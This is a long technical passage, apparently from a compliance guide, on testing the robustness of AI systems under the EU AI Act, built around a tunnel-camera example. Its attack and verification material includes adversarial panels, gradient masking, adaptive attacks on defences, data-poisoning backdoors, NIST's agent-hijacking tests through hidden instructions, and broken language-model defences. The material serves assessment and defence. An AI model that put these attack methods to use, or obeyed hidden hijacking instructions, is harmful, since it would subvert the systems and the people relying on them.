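The entry on knowledge is deliberately pessimistic. Researchers call a test white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box if the attacker sees only its outputs. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI similarly sorts attack techniques by whether they need full knowledge of the model or none. Few real attackers will have a copy of the tunnel's network, but copies leak, and the provider could not recover a leaked one. A white-box test also saves the testers time, though an outside assessor may not be able to get the same access.

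The tunnel differs most from the research literature in what the attacker is allowed to change. A typical study lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, for example by at most 8 steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255 (written as 8/255). To do this, an attacker would have to edit the video, and someone with that much access to the tunnel's network could simply replace the feed. The panel changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, so a good score against one attack is weak evidence about the other. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

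A provider can make any system look secure by assuming a weak attacker. If the table allowed only a postcard-sized panel, the test would be easy to pass and useless to the tunnel's owner. Each limit therefore needs a reason. For example, the limit might be two square metres because that is the largest panel a lorry could carry without attracting the police, and the file should say who made that judgement.

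### What a search can prove

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every permitted change. Testers cannot try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. This roughly means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Testers instead run an attack algorithm and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

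Suppose the provider has 500 clips of stopped lorries and the system detects the lorry in 490 of them. An algorithm then designs a simulated panel for each clip and hides the lorry from the system in 120 of the 490. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 370 ÷ 500, or 74%. A second algorithm succeeds on 55 of the remaining clips, which lowers the upper limit to 63%. The true value could be anywhere from zero to 63%. If the first algorithm had contained a bug and found nothing, the provider would have measured 98% with it, the same result that a robust model would have produced under a competent attack.

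To support a safety claim, the provider needs an upper limit on the system's failures. The held-out test gave one, but an attack gives only a lower limit. Each successful attack proves a failure, but no number of unsuccessful searches can rule out others. Certified bounds, where they are available, do set a minimum for robust accuracy. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(5) cannot demand complete resistance from a complex model, because nobody can foresee every attack. The provider still has to show that it searched hard for failures.

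The choice of attack affects measured robustness, even for well-studied models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers under two attacks with the same perturbation limit of 4/255. For eleven of them, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under the stronger attack. One model scored 48.4% under the weaker attack but 42.4% under the stronger one, which put it below a model it had beaten under the weaker attack.

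Testing at only one perturbation size is another weakness. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed that such tests can make a failed attack look like real robustness, and they recommended testing at several sizes. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 suggests a single fixed size, so a provider that follows it should add others and plot the results.

The plot also helps an assessor spot a broken attack. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies three checks that it credits to Athalye and colleagues. Attacks built on another model should not work better than attacks with full access to the model being tested. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step. Accuracy should fall towards zero as the permitted change grows. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit can replace the lorry with an empty road, so if the tunnel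 system still detects the lorry, the test is faulty. An assessor has good reason to reject a result that fails any of these checks, though passing them all does not show that the attack was strong.

### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

Most algorithms that search for adversarial examples follow the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A defence can make the gradient unreliable, such as by rounding the pixel values or adding random noise. The search then stalls, although adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscation, and it misled much of the field for several years.

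*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Developers responded by trying to attack their own defences in the same way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defences, most of which had been tested this way by their developers, and got past all thirteen.

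*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) retested several defences that clean up an image before the model sees it, and accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger attack than their developers had used. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), models with masked gradients kept an accuracy of 80 to 90% under a standard attack but were still fully breakable.

A defence that scores 0% can still have some value. *How many perturbations break this model?* also estimates how rare the successful changes are, and finds that some of the broken defences had a real effect under one of the two limits it tested. Making working panels rarer helps somewhat against an attacker who gets only 20 trips, but very little against one who can search at home with a copy of the network.

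The tunnel provider therefore needs more than a standard attack on a defended model. Somebody has to study how the defence works and design an attack against it, preferably someone who did not build the defence, since the developers in the second study had already tried this and missed what outsiders found.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapted attacks take skill and time, and their results are hard to compare. AutoAttack is meant to be a common minimum test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two follow the gradient, using different measures of error, and adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. The tester has no settings to tune, which removes one way of weakening the test, by accident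 or on purpose.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to image classifiers. It raises a flag when a result looks unreliable, accepts adapted attacks from outsiders and publishes the lowest score that anyone has obtained. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its entries in July 2026:

| Images | Limit per colour value | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
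|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The best CIFAR-10 score has risen by about nine points since 2021, when it was 66.6%. The most robust model on the list still misclassifies a quarter of these tiny photographs after changes too small to alter the right answer.

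Making a model robust also tends to reduce its accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. The tunnel system misses 2% of incidents against a threshold of 3%, so a defence that raised the miss rate by two points would make the provider's first claim false.

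RobustBench's limits matter more to an assessor than its ranking. Its newest model dates from 2024, and its image collections have not changed for years. It excludes models that have no usable gradients, that behave randomly or that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. A complete tunnel system would probably be hard to enter in RobustBench, because video compression and alarm logic both interrupt the gradient. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* notes that Tramèr and colleagues had already noticed several such cases.

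A provider can reasonably run AutoAttack on the neural network alone as a first check. A poor score is informative, but a good one shows only that the model withstood four well-known attacks under a threat model different from the tunnel's.

### What a red-team report must state

A red team's result depends on who was on the team and what they were allowed to do, so "our experts found no serious problems" is not evidence that an assessor can weigh. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists what teams preparing for the Act typically keep for each system, including threat models, red-team plans and runs, and records of fixes. For the tunnel, the report could contain:

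| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Objects on or beside the road, tested from lens to lane signal; no network intrusion |
| Access | A working copy of the system, with the network's internal parameters |
| Skills | Two specialists in machine-learning security and a former tunnel operator |
| Hours | 480 person-hours over four weeks |
| Attempts | 60 panels before the fix, 200 new ones after it |
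| Stopping rule | 200 attempts on the fixed version, set in advance |
| Findings and fixes | Three panels hid the lorry; the provider retrained the model |
| Retests | The three original panels, the 200 new ones and the held-out and smoke tests |

The retests deserve the closest reading because retraining on three successful panels may teach the model to recognise only those three, so the team needs new panels for the retests. The retests also include the held-out and smoke tests because the retrained network is a new version.

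Suppose none of the 200 new panels works. If the attempts are comparable and independent, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit on their success rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%, or about 1.5%

This result applies only to panels that the team made by the same method, with the same access, against the same version of the system. It does not cover an attacker with a better method. Even at a success rate of 1.5%, an attacker who used a fresh panel on each of 20 trips would have a 26% chance of hiding the lorry at least once.

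Independence is also hard to achieve, because a good red team learns from each attempt and changes later ones accordingly. If the 200 panels were small variations on five designs, the team would have made closer to five independent attempts, and the limit would be about 45%. The 1.5% figure therefore suits a fixed procedure that generates panels at random. For creative work, the report should describe what the team tried and omit the percentage.

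The stopping rule matters because a provider could restart the count after every fix until it gets a clean run, meaning one with no successful attacks. If attempts succeed 1.5% of the time and the fixes change nothing, each run of 200 attempts has about a 5% chance of being clean. After five runs, the chance of at least one clean run is 23%. An assessor who sees only the last run can't tell that earlier ones failed, so the report has to cover every run.

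### Differences between teams and the age of results

Most public evidence on how much red teams differ comes from language models, so only its general lesson applies to cameras. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST described tests of an AI agent against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and UK government AI institutes then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. An assessor who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent much more robust than one who saw both.

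NIST also repeated its attacks, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the attacks evidently worked much less often on some tasks than on others. Reports should specify whether a success rate is per attempt or per target.

Automation also changes the results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only about one user in twenty used automation, and those users may have been more skilled, so the gap probably overstates what the tools add.

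People still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers to a success rate near zero. Automated attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants defeated all twelve. A tunnel provider would do well to run automated attacks on every new version and to have a human team attack the system before the first sale and after any major change.

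In the same study, attacks had become stronger since the developers tested their defences, though the defences had not weakened. A red-team report can therefore go out of date even if the system hasn't changed. Because Article 15(1) requires security throughout the lifecycle, the tunnel provider should record the date of the test and the versions of the tools, set a date for the next exercise, and bring it forward if someone publishes a stronger attack than the ones it used. Repeating an automated test is cheap, but attackers can download the same tools.

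### The draft standard prEN 18282

The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers most of these steps. Under the draft, the provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects and tests measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack, and documents the work. The testing clause covers the life-cycle events that trigger a test, the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming and acceptance criteria.

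The stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the tunnel provider is unlikely to find a required number of attempts or a maximum success rate, because the whole testing clause fills about four pages and has to cover every kind of high-risk system. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that its measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the provider searched hard enough for attacks.

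The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would seem to exclude a two-square-metre panel. The panel does fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that read only the first definition might test pixel noise but not the lorry case.

The German comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If that date holds, the tunnel provider will have the text almost a year before its duties begin, though the Commission would still have to cite it. Security evaluators are already planning around the draft. Speakers at the ICCC, a conference on the Common Criteria scheme for security certification, proposed penetration tests of the AI-specific assets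 it lists. They said current practice concentrates instead on attacking the model itself.

### Poisoning and confidentiality attacks

Tests for the other attacks in Article 15(5) are less settled, and none has a shared protocol as widely used as AutoAttack. The draft has separate headings for poisoning and confidentiality tests.

Data poisoning is hard to detect from the finished model. An attacker who adds altered clips to the training data can create a backdoor, so that the system works normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. None of the provider's 2,000 held-out clips contains the mark, so the miss rate stays at 2%. The provider can test its safeguards by tampering with copies of its own data. Suppose it plants 20 different backdoors and its checks catch 17. The detection rate is then 85%, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 66%, but this applies only to backdoors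 like the ones it planted. The provider must also train 20 models to confirm that each backdoor works, which may be too expensive for a large network.

Model poisoning is even harder to detect when the tampering happens before the provider is involved. If the tunnel's network started from a pre-trained model that the provider downloaded, the provider cannot repeat the original training or inspect all the data. It can search for suspicious behaviour, but finding none does not prove that nobody tampered with the model. Most of the evidence will have to be records of where the pre-trained model came from and who could have changed it.

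The draft gives three examples of confidentiality attacks. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, model inversion reconstructs training data, and model extraction copies the model. Membership inference is the easiest to measure. The provider mixes 1,000 training clips with 1,000 that the model has never seen, and a tester uses the model's outputs to try to tell them apart. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. If the tester gets 1,060 right, or 53%, the model leaks a little, because chance would rarely produce a result that high. Even when the overall score is this close to 50%, the tester can sometimes identify a few clips with near certainty, and those may show somebody's face or number plate.

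Model extraction could also let an attacker search for a working panel on a copy of the tunnel's model, without the risk of 20 trips past the cameras. A provider that assumes a black-box attacker in its threat model therefore needs evidence that the model is hard to copy.

The Act does not define "model flaws". The draft defines a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and names implementation errors as one cause. If the final standard keeps that wording, a tunnel provider that follows it will have to test the model's code as well as its behaviour.

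## Certified bounds on robustness

When an attack on the tunnel system fails, a better attack may still succeed. A certified bound rests on a proof, called a certificate, that no attack can succeed within a defined set of changes to a given input. But these proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and they require a set of changes that can be written as a formula.

### Soundness and completeness

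*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as ε-robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε. It defines a certificate as a distance for which a program has established this. A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a distance, and tries to prove that the model is robust at that input within that distance.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. An unsound verifier is dangerous because a false certificate looks exactly like a true one, while an incomplete verifier only leaves some robust inputs without a certificate.

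Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of such networks is NP-complete, so it is hard to compute for the same reason as exact robust accuracy. Much of the research therefore focuses on incomplete verifiers.

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. If the tunnel's network reports an empty lane when a car has stopped there, a certificate for that frame means that the network will miss the car under every permitted change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the chosen distance.

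These guarantees are also local, so a proof about one frame does not extend to the next. Certified accuracy is measured on a sample and has sampling uncertainty like any other test result. If the tunnel provider certifies 300 of 500 frames, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the certified share of future frames is about 56%. That limit holds only if the future frames come from the same conditions.

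### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to obtain a certificate. It replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Take a network with two inputs that reports a stopped car when its score is above zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

score = h1 + h2 − 1

At the input (1, 0.5), h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0.5 and the score is 1. Now let each input change by up to 0.1:

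1. x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x1 − x2 between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
3. The score lies between 1.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.6 and 1.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 1.4.

The lower limit is above zero, so no change of up to 0.1 can make the network miss the car. The true range is narrower. When both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, x2 cancels out and the score is 2 × x1 − 1, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The interval method doesn't account for this cancellation because it bounds h1 and h2 separately. Its minimum of 0.6 would require x2 to be 0.4 in one formula and 0.6 in the other at the same time.

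With changes of up to 0.3, the same steps put h1 between 0.9 and 2.1 and h2 between 0 and 1.1. The lower limit on the score is 0.9 + 0 − 1 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the point. Yet the true minimum score is 0.4, so the network is robust there. An assessor therefore cannot conclude from a missing certificate alone that a network has a weakness.

### Tighter bounds

Splitting the problem closes the gap in this example. Cut the range of x2 at 0.5 and run the interval method on each half:

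| Range of x2 | Minimum of h1 | Minimum of h2 | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both limits are above zero, so the network is robust over the whole range. Branch and bound uses this idea, splitting the range until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. The number of pieces can double with each split, so the method is impractical for large networks.

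Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the inputs. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the score is never less than (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 1, or 2 × x1 − 1. With x1 at least 0.7, that gives 0.4, the exact minimum. ReLU(z) is also never less than zero, but using that fact for h2 gives the useless limit of −0.1 again. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, chooses among such bounds by optimisation and combines them with branch and bound.

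Another method uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The constant in the example is 2, so a score of 1 cannot reach zero at a distance of less than 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The nearest failure, at (0.5, 0.5), is exactly that far away.

For a classifier with several classes, Brau and colleagues give the certified distance as the difference between the two highest class scores, divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. The constant of an ordinary deep network is unknown, and multiplying the constants of its layers usually overestimates it greatly, which makes the certified distance tiny. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of at most 1, and train them to score the correct class well above the others. Each certificate then requires a single run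 of the model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the model. It turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote under random noise:

1. Make many copies of a frame and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Run the network on a first batch of copies. The most common answer becomes the smoothed model's answer.
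3. Run it on a fresh batch and count how often that answer comes up. A binomial limit, as in the held-out test, turns the count into p, a lower confidence limit on the answer's probability under noise.
4. If p is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58.

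The formula assumes the worst case, in which the 1% of noisy copies that may give a different answer all lie in one direction, more than 2.33 standard deviations from the original frame. An attacker would still have to move the frame 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58 in that direction before half the copies gave the other answer.

A radius of 0.58 limits the total change across the whole image, measured as Euclidean distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change spread evenly can alter each value by at most 0.58 ÷ √150,528 = 0.0015, or less than half of one brightness level out of 255. If an attacker changes only a panel of 40 by 40 pixels, each value in it can change by about two levels, whereas a printed black-and-white pattern changes values by up to 255 levels.

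The certificate is itself statistical. By the zero-failure formula, the provider needs 299 copies, all classified the same way, to get p = 0.99 with 95% confidence. Each certificate may then have a 5% chance of being wrong, which could mean 100 false certificates among 2,000 frames. At 99.9% confidence, the expected number falls to at most two, but each frame needs 688 such copies. Extra copies enlarge the radius slowly, and even 100,000 such copies give a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence.

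The certificate also covers only the smoothed model, so it does not apply if the provider installs the original network instead. Taking the vote in the tunnel requires a lot of computation, since 100 copies of each frame at 25 frames a second would mean 2,500 network runs a second for every camera. The noise, with a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, may also hide a dark car or a distant person.

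### Certified accuracy on images

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reported some of the strongest results so far for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. These certificates are deterministic, so they carry no sampling error of the kind that smoothing has. The radii use the same total distance as above:

| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1 |
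|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | |
| ImageNet, trained for the small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | | |
| ImageNet, trained for the large radius | 41.0% | | | 22.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the attack results on RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 test there allows every value to change by up to 8 levels. This allows a total distance of up to 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

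Certification greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 percentage points, and even the model trained for 0.14 got 43% of them wrong. A loss that large would far exceed the tunnel system's margin of one percentage point.

The defenders answer that the networks have been too small. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters reached 18.8% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network more than doubled the accuracy on unaltered images and raised certified accuracy by eight percentage points. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, they widened the network in steps from 1,024 to 4,096 units, and both accuracies rose at every step.

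More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. However, each doubling requires twice as much new data as the last, and the ImageNet results are still far from what a safety system needs.

Architecture is another obstacle to certification. The transformer models now common in vision and language are built around standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

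### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted wrong answers in two ways. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the property exactly when the organisers replayed it. Under the tolerant rule, it could fall short by up to a millionth. The results for the main track were:

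| Tool | Tasks solved (strict) | Wrong (strict) | Wrong (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox samples the inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, so its developer does not claim that those answers are sound. The other tools are meant to give proofs, at least in most of their modes.

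In 2026 the ranking grew to 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists α,β-CROWN first again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

A tunnel provider can learn more from the benchmarks than from the ranking about what it could hope to prove. One of the 2025 benchmarks uses a simplified version of YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around objects. The tool has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any bounded change to the image. This is close to what the provider would need to prove, but the benchmark's images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a full HD camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels.

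The two vision networks in the transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The largest network in the set, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks involve changing only one pixel.

### Where proofs are practical

Verification works best on problems like ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Its 45 small networks each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs score the possible turn advisories. Because every input has a physical meaning, a property can cover a whole region of situations instead of the surroundings of one test case. For example, a property could require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is within a set range, straight ahead and approaching.

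The benchmark has 186 such tasks. The tasks took from seconds to days when researchers first attempted them, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

The tunnel provider's image network is far too large to verify this way, but other parts of its system may not be. Suppose a small network takes five numbers, including the camera's confidence, the radar reading and the traffic speed, and decides whether to close the lane. The provider could try to prove that the network always closes the lane when the radar detects a stationary object and the camera's confidence is above 50%. The proof would cover every combination of inputs within the stated ranges.

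Ensembles of decision trees, which are common for tabular data such as personnel or credit records, can be even easier. They compare inputs with fixed thresholds, so only a change that crosses a threshold can matter. Take an invented system that recommends an employee for promotion if three trees add up to more than zero:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 hours of training? | +2 | −1 |
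| At least 3 years in the post? | +1 | −1 |
| At least 30 hours of training? | +1 | 0 |

An employee with 24 recorded training hours and 5 years scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If the record is wrong by up to 4 hours, no answer changes, so the recommendation is certain to stay the same. An error of 5 hours allows a counterexample, because with 19 recorded hours the score is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 and the employee loses the recommendation.

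The table also proves that additional training can never reduce an employee's score, because no "yes" scores lower than the corresponding "no". This is a global property because it holds for all employees at once. Under AESIA's guide, providers of high-risk systems should verify global properties as well as local ones, as far as the state of the art allows. According to the guide, global properties are harder to specify when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing by themselves.

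Real ensembles may contain hundreds of deeper trees, and checking them requires software and sometimes takes too long. AESIA also warns that formal methods can be unusable on tables that mix numbers, symbols and text, because there are many rows and it is hard to estimate how much each one may vary. Still, a provider of a modest tree-based system has little excuse for omitting a proof that a computer could finish in minutes.

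### Rotation, brightness and smoke

Critics usually object that certificates cover the wrong changes. Smoke that brightened every value in a 224 by 224 picture by only 20 levels would move the picture a distance of about 30, which is about fifty times the certified radius of 0.58. A certificate for small pixel changes therefore does not support the claim about smoke in the tunnel.

Defenders reply that certificates can cover disturbances other than pixel noise. This requires a function that applies the disturbance and has a bounded parameter for its strength, as AESIA describes. Brightness is the easiest case. In the two-input network above, suppose a brightness change adds b to both inputs. Then h1 is 1.5 + 2b, h2 stays at 0.5, and the score is 1 + 2b. For b between −0.3 and 0.3, the score is at least 0.4. Interval bound propagation finds this limit exactly because only b varies. The same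 method failed when the two inputs could each change by 0.3 independently.

Rotation is harder because every pixel takes its new value from a different part of the picture as the angle changes. A VNN-COMP benchmark called MetaRoom covers movements of an indoor camera. It gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during a movement, and the tools must prove that the label stays the same for every picture within those limits. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. AESIA's example is a car rotated by 5 degrees, and covering 5 degrees in either direction would take 20,000 such intervals for a single image.

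Another benchmark connects a classifier of handwritten digits to a generative network that has learned to slant the digits. The tools prove that the classifier is correct for every image the generator can produce within a certain range. The tunnel provider could do something similar with a generator of smoke, or with a simple formula that blends each pixel with grey. The proof would apply only to the simulated smoke. A verifier cannot determine whether real smoke behaves the same way, so the provider would still need the paired recordings from the smoke test to check this.

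A proof covering every possible pattern on the lorry's panel would be very valuable, but changes that large far exceed the limits in these benchmarks.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard on formal methods for neural networks. Its scope is how to select, apply and manage such methods in order to prove robustness properties. AESIA, drawing on the standard, lists four kinds of property:

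| Property | What the provider has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same, or within limits, when the input varies within a domain | The alarm does not depend on a small change in brightness |
| Sensitivity | The output varies by no more than a set amount | An insulin pump stays within the recommended dose |
| Relevance | The right inputs drive the output | The alarm depends on the car and not on the time printed on the video |
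| Reachability | A system acting step by step reaches its goal states or avoids its failure states | A ventilation controller never lets smoke flow towards the exits |

Most certificates in this section concern stability. Relevance differs because a person may have to judge the result. AESIA notes that two models can rely on different inputs and both be valid.

The standard complements the draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3. According to the draft, both formal and statistical assessments need a description of the domain of use and the perturbations the system is likely to meet. It presents statistical methods as a way to explore more varied conditions than formal methods can. A provider could therefore write one list of perturbations and mark where it has proved robustness and where it has only tested samples.

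ISO/IEC 24029-2 has no special legal weight in Europe. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* entry describes a plan to adopt the text unchanged, but lists the adoption at a preliminary stage dated January 2023.

### Does the Act require a proof?

Article 15 does not mention formal methods. AESIA's non-binding guide seems to go further: it says that statistical analysis can demonstrate a system's ability to keep its performance, but that testing this ability "requires some form of formal analysis". Taken literally, this requirement would be a serious problem for the tunnel provider, because no current tool can verify its network as a whole.

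The guide's example does not follow the literal reading. In it, the provider of an employee promotion system finds that it cannot develop a suitable formal method, so it plans to combine statistical and empirical tests instead. The guide presents this plan as acceptable. Elsewhere it says that experiments will in practice combine statistical, formal and empirical methods.

The wording may be a result of translation. The Spanish verb "probar" can mean "to test" or "to prove", and the sentence makes much more sense with "prove". Statistics can support a claim about robustness, but only formal analysis can prove it. An assessor has no good reason to reject the tunnel system just because it lacks a certificate. But if a provider's model is as small as the ACAS Xu networks, the assessor can reasonably ask why there is no proof, since Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the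 art.

AESIA also uses the term "formal" loosely. In its other example, the provider of the false-report detector counts how often certain words occur in a control group of reports. The provider then builds a function that classifies all of those reports correctly, and compares its results with the detector's, both inside and outside the group. AESIA calls this an incomplete formal method. But agreement on a sample proves nothing about how the detector handles reworded reports, and the function itself may be wrong about reports outside the control group. The provider should describe the comparison in its file as a useful cross-check.

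### Errors in verifiers and in arithmetic

A theorem about a network assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up millions of numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order. If a score is very close to the decision limit, the order can change whether the lane closes.

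Kaulen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore counted errors in two ways, one of which allowed a small tolerance. All the additional errors found with the tolerance were cases in which a tool had reported that a property held. NNV had 19 such errors in the 747 cases where it reported that a property held (2.5%). These proofs may still have been right about the exact property, because allowing a small tolerance can create a violation where there was none.

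Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 for that reason. A counterexample's input must now meet the conditions exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the opposite. They also held the software version fixed, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle which result is right in borderline cases. A provider can avoid most of the difficulty by requiring the proved score to exceed the limit by a clear margin.

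Programming errors are more worrying than rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws an attacker could exploit in the published code of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for a larger share of the digits.

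A common shortcut in calculating the Lipschitz constant can have the same effect. The power method approaches a layer's true constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. In the two-input example, an estimate of 1.6 instead of 2 would raise the certified distance from 0.5 to 0.625, beyond the point where the answer changes. Another method, Gram iteration, approaches the constant from above, so stopping early understates the certified distance, which is the safer error.

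The competition normally detects a faulty verifier only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a wrong proof earns full points. Two benchmarks avoid this by using questions with known answers. SoundnessBench contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find, so a verifier that claims to prove one very probably has a bug. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions.

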